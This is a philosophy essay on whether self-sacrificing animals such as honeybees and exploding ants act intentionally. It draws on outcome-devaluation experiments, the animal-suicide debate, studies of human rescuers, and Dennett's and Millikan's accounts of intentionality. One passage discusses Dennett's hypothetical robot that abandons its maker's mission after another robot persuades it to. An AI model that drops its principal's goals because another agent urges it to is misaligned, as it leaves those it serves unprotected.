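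In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version, with rats. Simplified a little, it goes like this:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food, say sugar pellets. It also gets a second kind of food that doesn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenter takes the lever away, gives the rat sugar pellets and then makes it ill with an injection, until it refuses to eat them. For rats in a control group, the illness follows the other food.
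3. The lever comes back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike sugar pressed less than the other group, as expected if rats press because they expect sugar and want it. If the sight of the lever simply triggered pressing because pressing had produced sugar in the past, both groups should have pressed equally, since nothing had changed the link between the lever and the response. The lever delivers nothing in the last step, so the rats can't learn there that pressing now brings something nasty. After much longer training, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit.

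The test would be much harder to run on a defending bee. A bee that loses its sting can't be tested again, so the experimenter would need a target that bees can sting without harming themselves, or would have to measure a threat, such as a raised abdomen with the sting out. The most obvious result of stinging is that the intruder leaves. Each bee would have to learn that stinging a particular dummy makes it retreat, while an unrelated event, such as a flash of light, happens whatever the bee does. Next, with no chance to sting, one group would see the dummy retreat and then get a mild shock. A control group would get the same number of shocks after the light, since shocks alone might change a bee's aggression. Finally, all the bees would meet a dummy that never retreats.

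If the bees that had come to dislike the dummy's retreat stung less, that would be good evidence that they had been stinging to drive it off. If the groups did not differ, the result would be much harder to interpret. Stinging might have become a habit, the bees might never have learned that stinging makes the dummy retreat, or stinging might be an instinct that never depended on its result.

That last possibility is a serious limitation. A bee can't learn a fatal sting by trial and error, so there is no learned result for an experimenter to devalue. Even if the test succeeded with a harmless dummy, it would show only that the bee cares whether an intruder retreats in a situation it has learned about, and a fatal sting might work differently.

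### Can an instinct be the animal's own?

Outcome devaluation tests for intentional agency. An animal that fails the test may still be acting, and Christine Korsgaard and Helen Steward give different reasons for thinking so.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009) and other work, Korsgaard analyses an action as a response to an incentive under a principle. The incentive is something the animal perceives in a way that matters to it, such as a predator to escape from. The principle determines what to do about it, and in nonhuman animals instinct supplies the principle. An animal's instincts are part of its nature, so when it flees by instinct, the movement comes from the animal and isn't just an effect of the predator. People can also step back from an incentive and ask whether it is a good reason to act, so they have to choose their principles. On this view, a nonhuman animal acts but lacks what the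 third grade, autonomous agency, requires.

For Korsgaard, an action must come from the animal's nature and respond to something the animal perceives as an incentive. Digestion and widening pupils also come from the animal's nature, but an animal doesn't digest in response to a perceived incentive. Because her view requires some kind of perception, it is narrower than Burge's, but an exploding ant that perceives its opponent could meet the requirement.

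For Korsgaard, instinct makes the movement the animal's own. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, focuses on what instinct doesn't determine. An animal isn't free to do without food or shelter, but it has some control over exactly where it goes and how it moves to get them, so Steward calls the animal a "settler" of these details. On her account, an agent can move at least parts of its body, has some form of subjectivity, and has at least simple states such as wanting, trying or perceiving. It also settles some of its own movements at about the time it makes them, so that nothing earlier has made them inevitable.

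Steward bases part of her argument on research on infants. In one experiment, 12-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a larger one. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that they expected it to take the efficient route. Children don't seem to understand false beliefs until much later, so the idea of an agent with a goal probably comes before the idea of a creature with beliefs. This is evidence about our concept of an agent, but it doesn't show whether a bee fits that concept, and Steward doesn't claim to have proved that any animal does.

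Steward's fourth mark is the most demanding. She says that if a few simple equations govern how a paramecium moves, nothing is left for the paramecium itself to settle, so she does not count it as an agent, though Burge does. She also attributes a moth's repeated flying into a light to an automatic response. She admits that this reasoning could lead to excluding worms and insects too, since they might turn out to be equally simple. It is also debatable whether the equations matter. Someone who thinks that human freedom is compatible with determinism will see no reason why a predictable bee could not be guiding its own flight. Fermín Fulda takes a middle position on bacteria, arguing that they are too adaptive to count as mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness of a thinking agent.

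Fred Dretske is less willing than Korsgaard or Steward to count instinctive behavior as agency. He denies that an instinctive movement happens because of what the individual's own inner states mean.

### Whether biology needs agency at all

Some biologists and philosophers would drop the general notion of biological agency. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, argues that agency is a psychological concept for describing people, and that applying it to all life risks implying that every organism has some hidden self-awareness. He and Richard Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is pursuing goals that an individual represents in its mind, which may be limited to a few animals with complex nervous systems. The other is adaptation, which natural selection explains. They see nothing left for a general notion of biological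 agency to explain.

One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is close to self-sacrifice. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards, while males that researchers keep away from females live longer. An observer who judged by the animal's own welfare would call this self-destructive. DiFrisco and Gawne say the only way to find out whether the behaviour is adaptive is to count the offspring.

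At the other extreme, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, maintain that there is no life without agency. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, is more moderate. He accepts that selection and ordinary mechanisms produce agency, but thinks it is a mistake to treat selection as a rival explanation to agency. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will give chase or which way the hare will turn, because those depend on things like hunger, terrain and past experience.

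Philip Ball is right that these are different questions. Hamilton's rule can explain why minor workers burst, but it doesn't determine which opponent a worker will grip or when she will contract her gaster. This doesn't establish that she is an agent, because the rule is consistent with a simple reflex controlling when she bursts.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a rough test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. It is a candidate if it could be moved elsewhere in its normal environment and still keep itself going and reproduce. Genes and organs usually fail because they need an exact position in a larger system, while most organisms and many insect colonies pass. Bourrat and Barron don't single out the sterile worker, which is an awkward case. Applied strictly, the test seems to favour the colony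 over the worker, since she can't reproduce and, in a species like the honeybee, won't last long alone. Her death would then be a little like a body shedding a cell. But even if the colony is a candidate, the worker may still be guiding her own movements.

### The sting, the rupture and the torpedo

The tests give different results for different stages of the same event.

| Test | Honeybee's sting | Ant's rupture | Torpedo |
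|---|---|---|---|
| Does the individual guide the movement? | Yes in the attack, no once the sting has torn off | Probably while gripping, unknown for the contraction | It corrects its course, but the guidance may not be its own |
| Is it coordinated behaviour of the whole organism? | Yes | Probably | No, since it isn't an organism |
| Is there feedback from the goal? | Yes in the approach | Probably before the burst | Yes, up to impact |
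| Does it change if the result loses value? | Untested for a fatal sting | Untested, and the act happens only once | There is no learned result to devalue |
| Does it come from the animal's own instincts? | Yes | Yes, if the ant perceives the enemy | No |
| Does the individual settle the details? | Plausibly | Less clearly | No |

The honeybee is an unusually clear example of Frankfurt's contrast. She is doing something when she chases an intruder and drives in her sting. She doesn't guide the tearing of the sting from her body, because the barbs cause it. The detached sting keeps pumping venom, which still helps defend the nest, but she can no longer guide it.

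The exploding ant is harder to judge. The way a worker grips her opponent before she bursts suggests that she is positioning herself, and this is the best evidence that she guides the attack. The contraction that splits her body may be more like the frog's strike, which is aimed beforehand and can't be corrected once it begins. If she shifts her grip when the opponent moves, and relaxes if the opponent disappears before her body wall gives way, the burst is the end of an act that she controls. If the contraction always runs to completion once something touches her in the right place, the rupture itself is closer to a reflex such as a sneeze, even though she walked to the fight.

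On feedback alone, the torpedo has a better claim to agency than the ant, since it can keep correcting its course until it hits the ship. But it lacks an individual to whom the steering belongs. The bee's corrections are part of a life in which she also feeds, rests and finds her way home, whereas a torpedo is little more than a motor, a warhead and a steering mechanism. Steward allows that a machine with enough flexibility and intelligence might have to count as an agent, whatever its material, though she suspects that biology will turn out to be necessary. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, go further and argue that any agency a machine appears to have reflects the people who made it. That is plausible for the torpedo's goal, which its makers chose, but less so for the corrections, which its own mechanism makes once it is running.

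## Whether a self-sacrificing animal intends to die

It is hard to believe that a honeybee wants to die, or even knows that a sting will kill her, so she may well not intend to die. But the attack could still be her own doing, because an individual can do something intentionally without intending all of its consequences. Some people overlook this when they conclude that instinct causes her death by acting through her, and that the attack as a whole therefore can't be her own doing.

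### One act under several descriptions

When a bee attacks a bear, she contracts some muscles, drives in her sting, injects venom, hurts the bear and fatally injures herself. On Davidson's theory, these are five descriptions of one event. You can stretch the description of what someone did to include more of its consequences, or squeeze it until it covers only a bodily movement. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain in *Action* that philosophers call this the accordion effect. As in the burglar example, the act is intentional only under the descriptions that fit the agent's reason for doing it.

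Even a result that an agent knows about and welcomes may not be part of the agent's reason for acting. Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes he can get one there, but that isn't why he goes. So even if a bee somehow knew that stinging would kill her, it wouldn't follow that she stung in order to die.

A bee can live for days after losing her sting, so it is odd to say that she killed herself when she stung. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) discusses a similar puzzle about a poisoner whose victim dies much later. It seems hard to deny that the poisoning was the killing, yet the poisoning was over before the victim died. Davidson proposed one solution and later replaced it. Whichever solution is right, a bee that has lost her sting doesn't have to do anything more to die, so there is no second act that would need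 its own intention.

A more serious obstacle is that Davidson didn't think bees have beliefs or desires. He also held that every action is intentional under at least one description, so by his standards a bee's attack isn't an action. But Maria Alvarez and John Hyman argue in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998) that some human actions aren't intentional under any description, and that some inanimate things are agents. If they are right, a bee could act without intending anything, although a notion of agency that includes inanimate things is easy to satisfy.

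You can accept Davidson's point about descriptions without accepting his view of animals. If a bee does have intentions, they could be entirely about the bear.

### The part that death plays

One way to tell what someone is aiming at is to ask what they would have done if things had been different. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum give the example of Mary, who eats asparagus because it is healthy and would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy. For self-sacrifice, you can ask whether the agent would have done the same thing if it could have survived. Someone who kills himself so that his family can collect his life insurance would not, because the plan fails if he lives. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades would, and he would be glad to survive.

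By this test, a honeybee's death looks like a side effect. The torn-off sting still helps the colony, but the bee's death adds nothing to that benefit. Some bees keep chasing the intruder after losing their sting, as you'd expect if the behaviour is directed at the intruder. The *Trigona* bees that bit the felt flag are similar, since those that nobody pulled eventually let go.

The exploding ant is a harder case because her death results directly from the means she uses. But a worker might squeeze her gaster against an opponent without knowing that it will split. Even an ant that did understand could intend the rupture without intending to die, because the defence would work just as well if the gaster wall could heal afterwards.

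An octopus mother's death is a later consequence of caring for her eggs, and the care doesn't depend on her dying. The *Forelius* ants that seal the nest from outside also die later, and the entrance would be just as well hidden if they survived until morning.

The scorpion in the fire dies by accident, and its death benefits nobody. If the heat kills it, it has not killed itself, even if it wanted to die. An intentional death also has to come about in roughly the way the agent had in mind. Davidson imagines a man who shoots at somebody and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and caused his death, but he does not seem to have killed him intentionally.

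None of these animals needs to die for its behaviour to succeed. Similarly, Preti (2018) argues in *Animal suicide* that people and animals who give their lives defending or rescuing their kin usually don't aim to die. Strictly speaking, Sun Probe doesn't either. Its aim is to collect data, and the mission could still succeed if a better heat shield saved the probe. The probe and the soldier differ from the bee because they know they won't survive their actions.

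### The argument that animals cannot commit suicide

A debate about animal suicide has looked closely at what an animal would need in order to aim at its own death. The argument that animals can't do this goes roughly as follows:

1. To commit suicide, an individual must intend to bring about its own death.
2. To intend that, it needs a concept of itself, since it has to think of itself as the one who will die.
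3. It also needs a concept of death.
4. No nonhuman animal has both concepts and can form an intention with them.
5. So no nonhuman animal can commit suicide.

Peña-Guzmán (2017), in *Can nonhuman animals commit suicide?*, replied that self-destructive behaviour in humans and other animals varies along a continuum. He argued that animals also suffer from negative emotions and mental disorders, that self-destructive behaviour is varied, and that researchers use animals as models for studying human suicide. Using them this way presumably makes sense only if the animals share something of what they model.

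Peña-Guzmán challenges premise 4 by arguing that some animals may have the necessary mental abilities. He also drops premise 1, because his continuum defines suicide by behaviour, without mentioning mental states. A terminally ill patient's informed decision is at one end, and the scorpion's supposed sting is at the other. One reason he gives is that young children and people with cognitive impairments can kill themselves without fully grasping what they are doing. In IAI's *To Be, Or Not To Be*, he complains that people picture every suicide as Hamlet debating whether to live, which makes the idea of a suicidal dog or horse seem absurd.

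His article drew 19 commentaries. In one of the most critical, *Animal suicide*, Mikhalevich (2018) objects that the continuum groups behaviours by how they look and ignores their causes. An exploding ant's behaviour is an adaptation, while the scorpion's thrashing is probably an accident, so grouping them doesn't help explain either. She compares this to confusing the Italian gesture for "hello" with the American gesture for "goodbye".

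Mikhalevich also thinks that Peña-Guzmán misunderstands evolutionary continuity. Evolution gives us reason to expect similar minds where species share the relevant ancestry, faced similar selection pressures or developed under similar constraints. It doesn't imply that every human trait exists to some degree in all animals. But she thinks a better theory might explain why humans and ants both produce something like suicide bombing in war, humans through culturally shared beliefs and ants through chemical signals.

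In *Post-Darwin skepticism and run-of-the-mill suicide* (2018), Hadley makes the more basic objection that placing animal behaviour on a continuum of self-destruction doesn't establish that animals can kill themselves intentionally. This seems right, since a twitch isn't a greeting even if you can place it on a continuum of arm movements that includes a friendly wave. Hadley adds that you can accept that animals are self-conscious and still doubt that they have what ordinary suicide requires.

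### Which premises survive

The first premise holds in a weakened form. Preti points out that we don't count a death as suicide when someone falls from a window because they thought they could fly, although the behaviour may look the same to an onlooker. In response to the example of children, Mikhalevich keeps the requirement of intention but relaxes what counts as the right intention. A child may intend to be dead without understanding everything that death involves.

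Preti's own definition is less clear, because he says that the intention to die is central but also counts as suicide any death that results from actions a person began "knowing or expecting that fatal outcome", whatever their goal. By that wording, the soldier who throws himself on a grenade commits suicide, although he isn't aiming to die. To separate self-sacrifice from suicide, we need to distinguish intending death from expecting it.

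Baum (2018), in *What is suicide?*, doubts that intention is a very useful criterion, because it is hard to establish even in humans. A coroner may be unable to tell whether an overdose was an accident. A monk who sets himself on fire may be making a political protest and not trying to die. Baum would prefer to study the causes of self-injury in general, as a Martian observing both humans and dolphins might. That may be a better way to prevent deaths, but the coroner's difficulty is finding out what the person intended, and the monk example makes sense only if his intention matters.

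The premises about self and death also hold if they require only modest concepts. An animal can't aim at its own death unless it can somehow represent that outcome, but it might be enough for it to understand that dead animals no longer do what living animals do, that they won't start again, and that it can die too. The last point is separate, since an animal might understand that others die without ever applying the idea to itself.

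Behaviour around death is weak evidence of even this much. Peña-Guzmán cites what he considers death rituals in animals, but Ristau, in *Self, death, and suicide* (2017), thinks that simpler interpretations are available. Baum notes that an animal can respond to the loss of a companion without having a concept of death. The dying *Temnothorax* workers are a good warning here. They leave the nest when their own death is near, which sounds like knowledge of mortality, but a response to some bodily change would produce the same behaviour. (They aren't killing themselves either, since they are dying already.)

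Premise 4 is the weakest as stated, because it covers every nonhuman animal. In *Evolutionary continuity*, Benvenuti (2017) places the burden of proof on those who assume that a human behaviour has no counterpart in other sentient animals. In *Animal suicide and "anthropodenial"*, Hediger (2018) warns that we can also err by ruling out shared traits in advance, a mistake the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. These are good reasons not to treat the premise as obvious, but they aren't evidence against it.

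On the other side, Preti says that research on thousands of species has found nothing comparable to human suicide in the wild. He dismisses the popular stories of dolphins that stop breathing and whales that strand themselves on purpose, and says that a deer that hurls itself against the walls of its enclosure is trying to get out. But if intention is as hard to detect as Baum says, field observations might miss it. The fairest conclusion is probably that nobody has shown that any animal kills itself intentionally, and that whether a great ape or a dolphin could remains an open question. There is no evidence that ants and bees have the concepts they would need to intend their own deaths.

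Whether an animal could intend to die matters for ethics as well as science. Mikhalevich notes that the permissibility of assisted suicide depends largely on whether the patient can understand and consent. If an animal could come to believe that its life was no longer worth living, we would have to ask whether it could consent to help in dying. This question doesn't arise for a self-sacrificing bee, because defending a nest doesn't require judging whether to go on living.

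### People who act without stopping to think

Peña-Guzmán lists free will among the supposed requirements for suicide. Schrynemakers, in *Free will and animal suicide* (2022), suggests that it is a mistake to assume that a free choice must be conscious or self-reflective, or that freedom can't come in degrees. Doubts about insect agency often rest on a similar assumption, that an ant can't really be acting if she bursts quickly and automatically, without deliberating. If that reasoning were sound, it should also apply to people when they act quickly and without deliberating.

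Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, studied recipients of the Carnegie Hero Fund Commission's medal, which honours civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily take extraordinary risks to save somebody they aren't responsible for. Rand and Epstein searched news reports about people who received the medal between December 1998 and June 2012, and found 51 statements in which rescuers described how they had decided to act.

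They then recruited 312 people online, explained the difference between intuition and deliberation, and asked each to rate 16 statements on a scale from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, they mixed in 25 statements by people who had gotten good results by following their intuition and 25 by people who had gotten them by reasoning carefully. In a second study, they used software to look for words that express inhibition, on the theory that deliberation often works by holding back a first impulse.

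| Statements | Average rating | Share with inhibitory words |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers | 2.61 | 13.5% |
| Intuitive decisions | 2.84 | 8% |
| Deliberate decisions | 6.23 | 40% |

On both measures, the rescuers differed significantly from the deliberate group but not from the intuitive group. To check whether the rescuers simply had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the rescues and estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute. The rescuers in those cases also sounded far more intuitive than the deliberate group, and there was no significant relationship between the estimated time and the ratings.

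The study measures how rescuers talked, which may differ from how they decided. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that memories of frightening events may be distorted, and that the rescuers who gave interviews, or whose interviews newspapers printed, may not be typical. Rescuers may also play down their part out of modesty. For the comparison statements, Rand and Epstein used the clearest examples they could find of each style, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the styles. Interviews after the event also leave out the people who died, whose cases are the closest to self-sacrifice. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 lost their lives.

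Later researchers have tested rescuers directly. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (2023) included 27 Carnegie medallists in tests that covered risk-taking and impulsive decision-making. These tests can show what rescuers are generally like, but not what they were thinking during the rescue.

The exact proportion of intuitive rescues doesn't matter much for the argument about agency, though. Christine Marty, one of the medallists, was a 21-year-old student when she rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood. She said afterwards, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it." Even if this is literally true, nobody would conclude that the rescue merely happened to her. So deliberating beforehand can't be necessary for action, or even for intentional action, and the speed of an ant's response doesn't rule out either.

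### What might still disqualify an animal

Marty could have stopped to deliberate, whereas an ant presumably can't. A person's quick reaction can also result from earlier choices. *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, which examines testimonies from the London Bridge attack of 2019, describes a man named Frost who had trained himself while growing up in South Africa to override his fear when somebody else was in danger. Rand and Epstein suggest a less deliberate process, in which people learn from daily life that helping usually benefits them, come to help by default, and sometimes do so even when it is extremely dangerous.

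This is a real difference between people and ants, but it mainly concerns autonomous agency. Frost examined one of his own dispositions and changed it. A person who had always been fearless and had never thought about it would still intend to save the victim. *Dual-process model of courage* (2024) defines courageous acts as both intentional and deliberate, yet it allows that someone who jumps into a pool to save a drowning person may be responding intuitively. The jump is hard to classify only if an intentional act must also be deliberate.

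Rescuers can also say what they were doing. Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, saw a man stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery and went for him at once. He recalled thinking that he had to get the man out of the door and that the man could kill him too. He also said, "I think it was just instinct." So a person can attribute an act to instinct and still have had a clear goal, a means of reaching it and some idea of the danger. But his act was presumably intentional because those thoughts guided it, and we know this because he could report them. If intentional action required such a report, no animal without language could act intentionally, however intelligent.

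A more plausible requirement is that the behaviour depends on what the individual takes to be true. Marty would have stopped if she had learned that the car was empty, whether by looking inside or by hearing somebody shout it. Some defenders of the causal theory use this kind of sensitivity to explain why Davidson's nervous climber does not let go of the rope intentionally. He would have lost his grip even if he had realised that a safety latch held the rope to his hips.

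Nobody knows whether an exploding ant is sensitive in this way. If a few cues from an enemy's body set off the contraction regardless of what else she perceives, she is probably not acting on a representation of the situation. If she combines different kinds of information about what she is facing, and holds back when it indicates no threat, the case for intentional agency is much better. To intend an attack, she would need to represent the intruder in some way and want it stopped. She could do both without any idea that she is about to die.

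## Original and derived intentionality in organisms and machines

Just as an ant can't intend to stop an intruder without representing it, Sun Probe can't want to study the Sun unless one of its internal states is about the Sun. Many philosophers think that a machine's states are never about anything in their own right. If they are right, then when a machine destroys itself for its makers, only the makers have desires of their own.

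### Borrowed meaning

The word "ant" on a page is about ants because people use it that way. It has derived intentionality, or aboutness that comes only from a maker or user. Original intentionality doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes or interpretation, and human thoughts are the obvious candidates. John Searle argued that computers have only the derived kind. In his best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The answers make sense to people outside, but the man understands none of them, and Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position.

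Daniel Dennett rejects this view but explains its appeal well. An encyclopedia contains information only because people designed it for their own use. If you load it into a computer that answers typed questions, some users may feel they are talking to somebody, but it is still a reference book. A chess computer has states that stand for the position on the board, and it seems to want to win, but people gave it that goal. Dennett calls this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument".

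The difference is easiest to see in cases of error. A state that is about something can misrepresent it, so a theory of what a state means must also explain when it is mistaken. Saul Kripke pointed out that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. A clock that runs backwards is broken only if its designer did not intend it to run that way. Kripke would not say the same about people, since we seem to know directly what we mean by a word like "plus".

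### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) starts with a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, which means roughly "this is a genuine quarter". A metal slug can do the same, and then we say the machine has made a mistake. But physically the machine works the same way in both cases. It is a quarter detector, and not a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

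Someone then ships the machine to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't distinguish those minted between 1966 and 1984 from the US coins. The machine is unchanged inside and enters the same physical state in response to the same coins, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

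Dennett thinks that what the machine's first acceptance of a balboa means depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it can detect balboas, the first acceptance is already correct. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, though people may soon notice that the machine is useful and adopt it. Dennett also imagines that the machine has a counter showing the 1,435,792 coins it accepted in the United States. The count makes no difference, because what matters is what somebody selected the machine to do.

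Dennett's opponents can accept all this, because they don't think a vending machine's states really mean anything. They disagree with him about people. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Then someone secretly moves him to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, and he sees one of those. Dennett's opponents hold that there is a fact about whether Jones now mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes he is seeing one of the local animals. Dennett thinks that if both interpretations fit equally well, there is no such fact.

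Jonathan Bennett objects in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a vending machine is the wrong kind of example. Even the simplest creature with beliefs and desires does whatever it thinks will get it what it wants, and the machine does nothing like this. His objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to Dennett's next example, which can pursue a goal in many different ways.

### The robot and the sleeper

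Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could put it in a fixed installation, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. Since you'll be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid danger, compete with other people's robots and decide when to form alliances with them. To do this well, it will probably need to monitor its own inner states and be able to report them.

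On the view Dennett attacks, this robot still has only derived intentionality. It may seem to decide, wonder and plan, but it doesn't really do so, because it exists only to protect you.

Dennett mentions in passing that the robot might do something suicidal if another robot persuaded it to put a different mission first. This challenges the view that the robot's goals are only its maker's. You built the robot to keep you alive, and its destruction defeats that purpose. If it walks into a furnace to help the other robot, its goal can't come from you in any simple way. The goal may come from whoever built the other robot, in which case your robot resembles the cricket that jumps into water because of a worm. Or your robot may be malfunctioning. But neither explanation accounts for the fact that, as far as anyone can tell from outside, your robot considered a case for changing its mission and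 then changed it.

If everything the robot does with its ability to plan derives from the maker who gave it that ability, then derivation requires very little. By the same standard, a soldier's decision to die for his comrades would derive from the people who taught him to reason.

### The parity argument

Dennett's next step is to compare the robot with us. Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett thinks that a person stands to their genes roughly as the robot stands to the sleeper. The argument goes like this:

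1. Anything that exists because of a design for serving another's ends has only derived intentionality.
2. Natural selection designed organisms, including people, to serve the ends of their genes.
3. So either people have only derived intentionality, or premise 1 is false and the robot may have original intentionality after all.

Dennett takes the first option. He thinks that our intentionality is real, but that a shopping list in your head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper.

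The second premise would have been easier to defend before Darwin. *The Emergence of Instinct* quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that animals seem to foresee the future because God, who really does foresee it, planted their instincts in them. On that view, a nest-building bird's purpose literally derives from God's. Natural selection, by contrast, doesn't foresee or want anything, and genes have "ends" only as a figure of speech. Dennett admits that this looks embarrassing for him, because he seems to derive our real intentionality from something that has it only metaphorically.

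Dennett answers that selection can favour a trait for a reason that nobody represents. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic noise, so there is a reason we have hearts even though nobody ever had it in mind. He says that if anything has original intentionality, it is the process of natural selection.

Natural selection explains how evolved traits can have purposes, but those purposes are not obviously derived, because nobody assigned them.

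Words on a page get their meaning from people who already mean something by them, but natural selection involves no one who means anything. By the definition above, a state whose meaning comes only from selection has original intentionality, since its meaning doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Dennett can call this intentionality derived only by using "derived" in a broader sense.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a similar point in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They find four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. (The third is hard to combine with the second, which relies on the distinction.) They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. They say that even if people are born with some representations,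 these aren't representations for the genes, because genes don't use them. Menary (2010), responding to their later work, objects that they have no naturalistic theory of what gives thoughts their underived content. He is right, but this doesn't make Dennett's argument succeed.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett wrote that he was dumbfounded by how readily philosophers had dismissed the idea that we are survival machines. He said the biology was "not even controversial" because nobody disputes that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. But it is less clear how much that process explains, even if everyone accepts that it produced our bodies.

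Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises two problems for Dennett's argument. The first comes from Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates individuals and doesn't explain why the survivors have their traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful trait. The one without it dies, and the other has a daughter who inherits it. She has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her parent's sibling had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay has also argued against Sober, but still thinks Dennett is relying on a very controversial claim.

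The second problem is circularity. To say that your heart is for pumping because selection favoured past hearts for pumping, you need to know that your heart and those hearts are the same kind of thing. You can't establish this by shape, since a fish's heart looks quite different from yours and a malformed heart is still a heart. Nor can you establish it by common descent, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg descend from the same limb but are different kinds of thing. The natural answer, that hearts are things with the function of pumping blood, relies on the notion of function we were trying to explain. If this objection works, it applies well beyond Dennett, because the idea that traits get their functions from past selection is a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, as Butlin (2022) notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*.

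There are good reasons to reject premise 2, at least if "designed" means what it means for a robot. Rejecting it breaks the parity between people and robots, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks original intentionality. Nanay stresses that his paper doesn't show that computers can't think. Showing that they can't would require premise 1 to be true, and it is doubtful too. Something outside a thing can help to explain one of its features without the feature being derived from it. Nanay's example is a white shirt, which is still white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it, though nobody would call its colour "derived" from that.

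Guard dogs are a closer case because people breed them to risk their lives for sheep. But when a guard dog sees a wolf, what it sees doesn't depend on what the breeder had in mind. Someone could fairly reply that dogs' ancestors could see wolves long before anyone bred them, whereas a robot has no such earlier history. But they would then be conceding that serving another's ends doesn't make the difference. The difference depends on how the individual's states came to mean anything, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske have each tried to explain.

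### What a sting is for

Millikan's central idea, from a 1984 book, is the proper function. A trait's proper function is what earlier instances of the trait did that led selection to favour them. This may differ from what the trait does now, or even can do. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

The same idea can explain meaning. When honeybees smell alarm pheromone, they become more likely to attack. In the past, this response helped colonies only when an enemy was nearby, so the scent and the inner state it produces in a bee both mean roughly that an enemy is nearby. If an experimenter releases the scent in an empty room, the signal is false, even if nobody interprets it and the bee doesn't understand it.

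This account gives no special place to an organism's own survival, so a bee's sting can do exactly what it is for and still kill the bee. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, discusses a bacterium that steers by the Earth's magnetic field. In northern seas, following the field takes it down, away from the surface oxygen that would kill it. Someone with a magnet can lead it up to the surface, where it dies even though its magnetic detector is working properly. Unlike the bee's behaviour, which may have succeeded, the bacterium's has failed to do what it evolved to do.

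The bacterium raises the same problem as the coin detector, because its detector's job could be to find magnetic north or to find water with little oxygen. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye could have wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled a small dark thing. Dennett thinks there may be no right answer in such cases. Millikan's approach favours the fly, because catching small dark things helped frogs only when the things were food. It would likewise suggest that the state that makes an ant burst is about an enemy and not just a certain smell or touch.

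Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, observes that something unique to one individual can have a proper function that comes from evolutionary history. If a chameleon turns a shade that no chameleon has turned before, the new colour is still for camouflage, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. In the same way, a response that a bee learned yesterday can have a function because the bee's ability to learn has one.

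Still, not everything with a function is an agent. Butlin points out that a heart can perform its function well or badly without being an agent. The same is true of a bee's detached sting, which performs its function but isn't trying to do anything.

Any theory that bases meaning on history faces a famous objection. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan and Dretske among the philosophers whose theories imply that this creature's states aren't about anything, at least at first. If the copy were of a soldier, and it immediately threw itself on a grenade, these theories would imply that it had no belief about the grenade and no wish to save anyone. Many people find this absurd. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion, that such a creature wouldn't be an agent straight away.

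### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske wanted a theory in which meaning makes a difference to what an animal does. A thing can have a meaning that plays no part in its effects. For example, a love letter and a gas bill of the same weight push a kitchen scale down equally far. If beliefs move the body only through their physical properties, their meaning might be just as irrelevant to behavior. According to *It Is What You Think*, Jerry Fodor called this worry "epiphobia".

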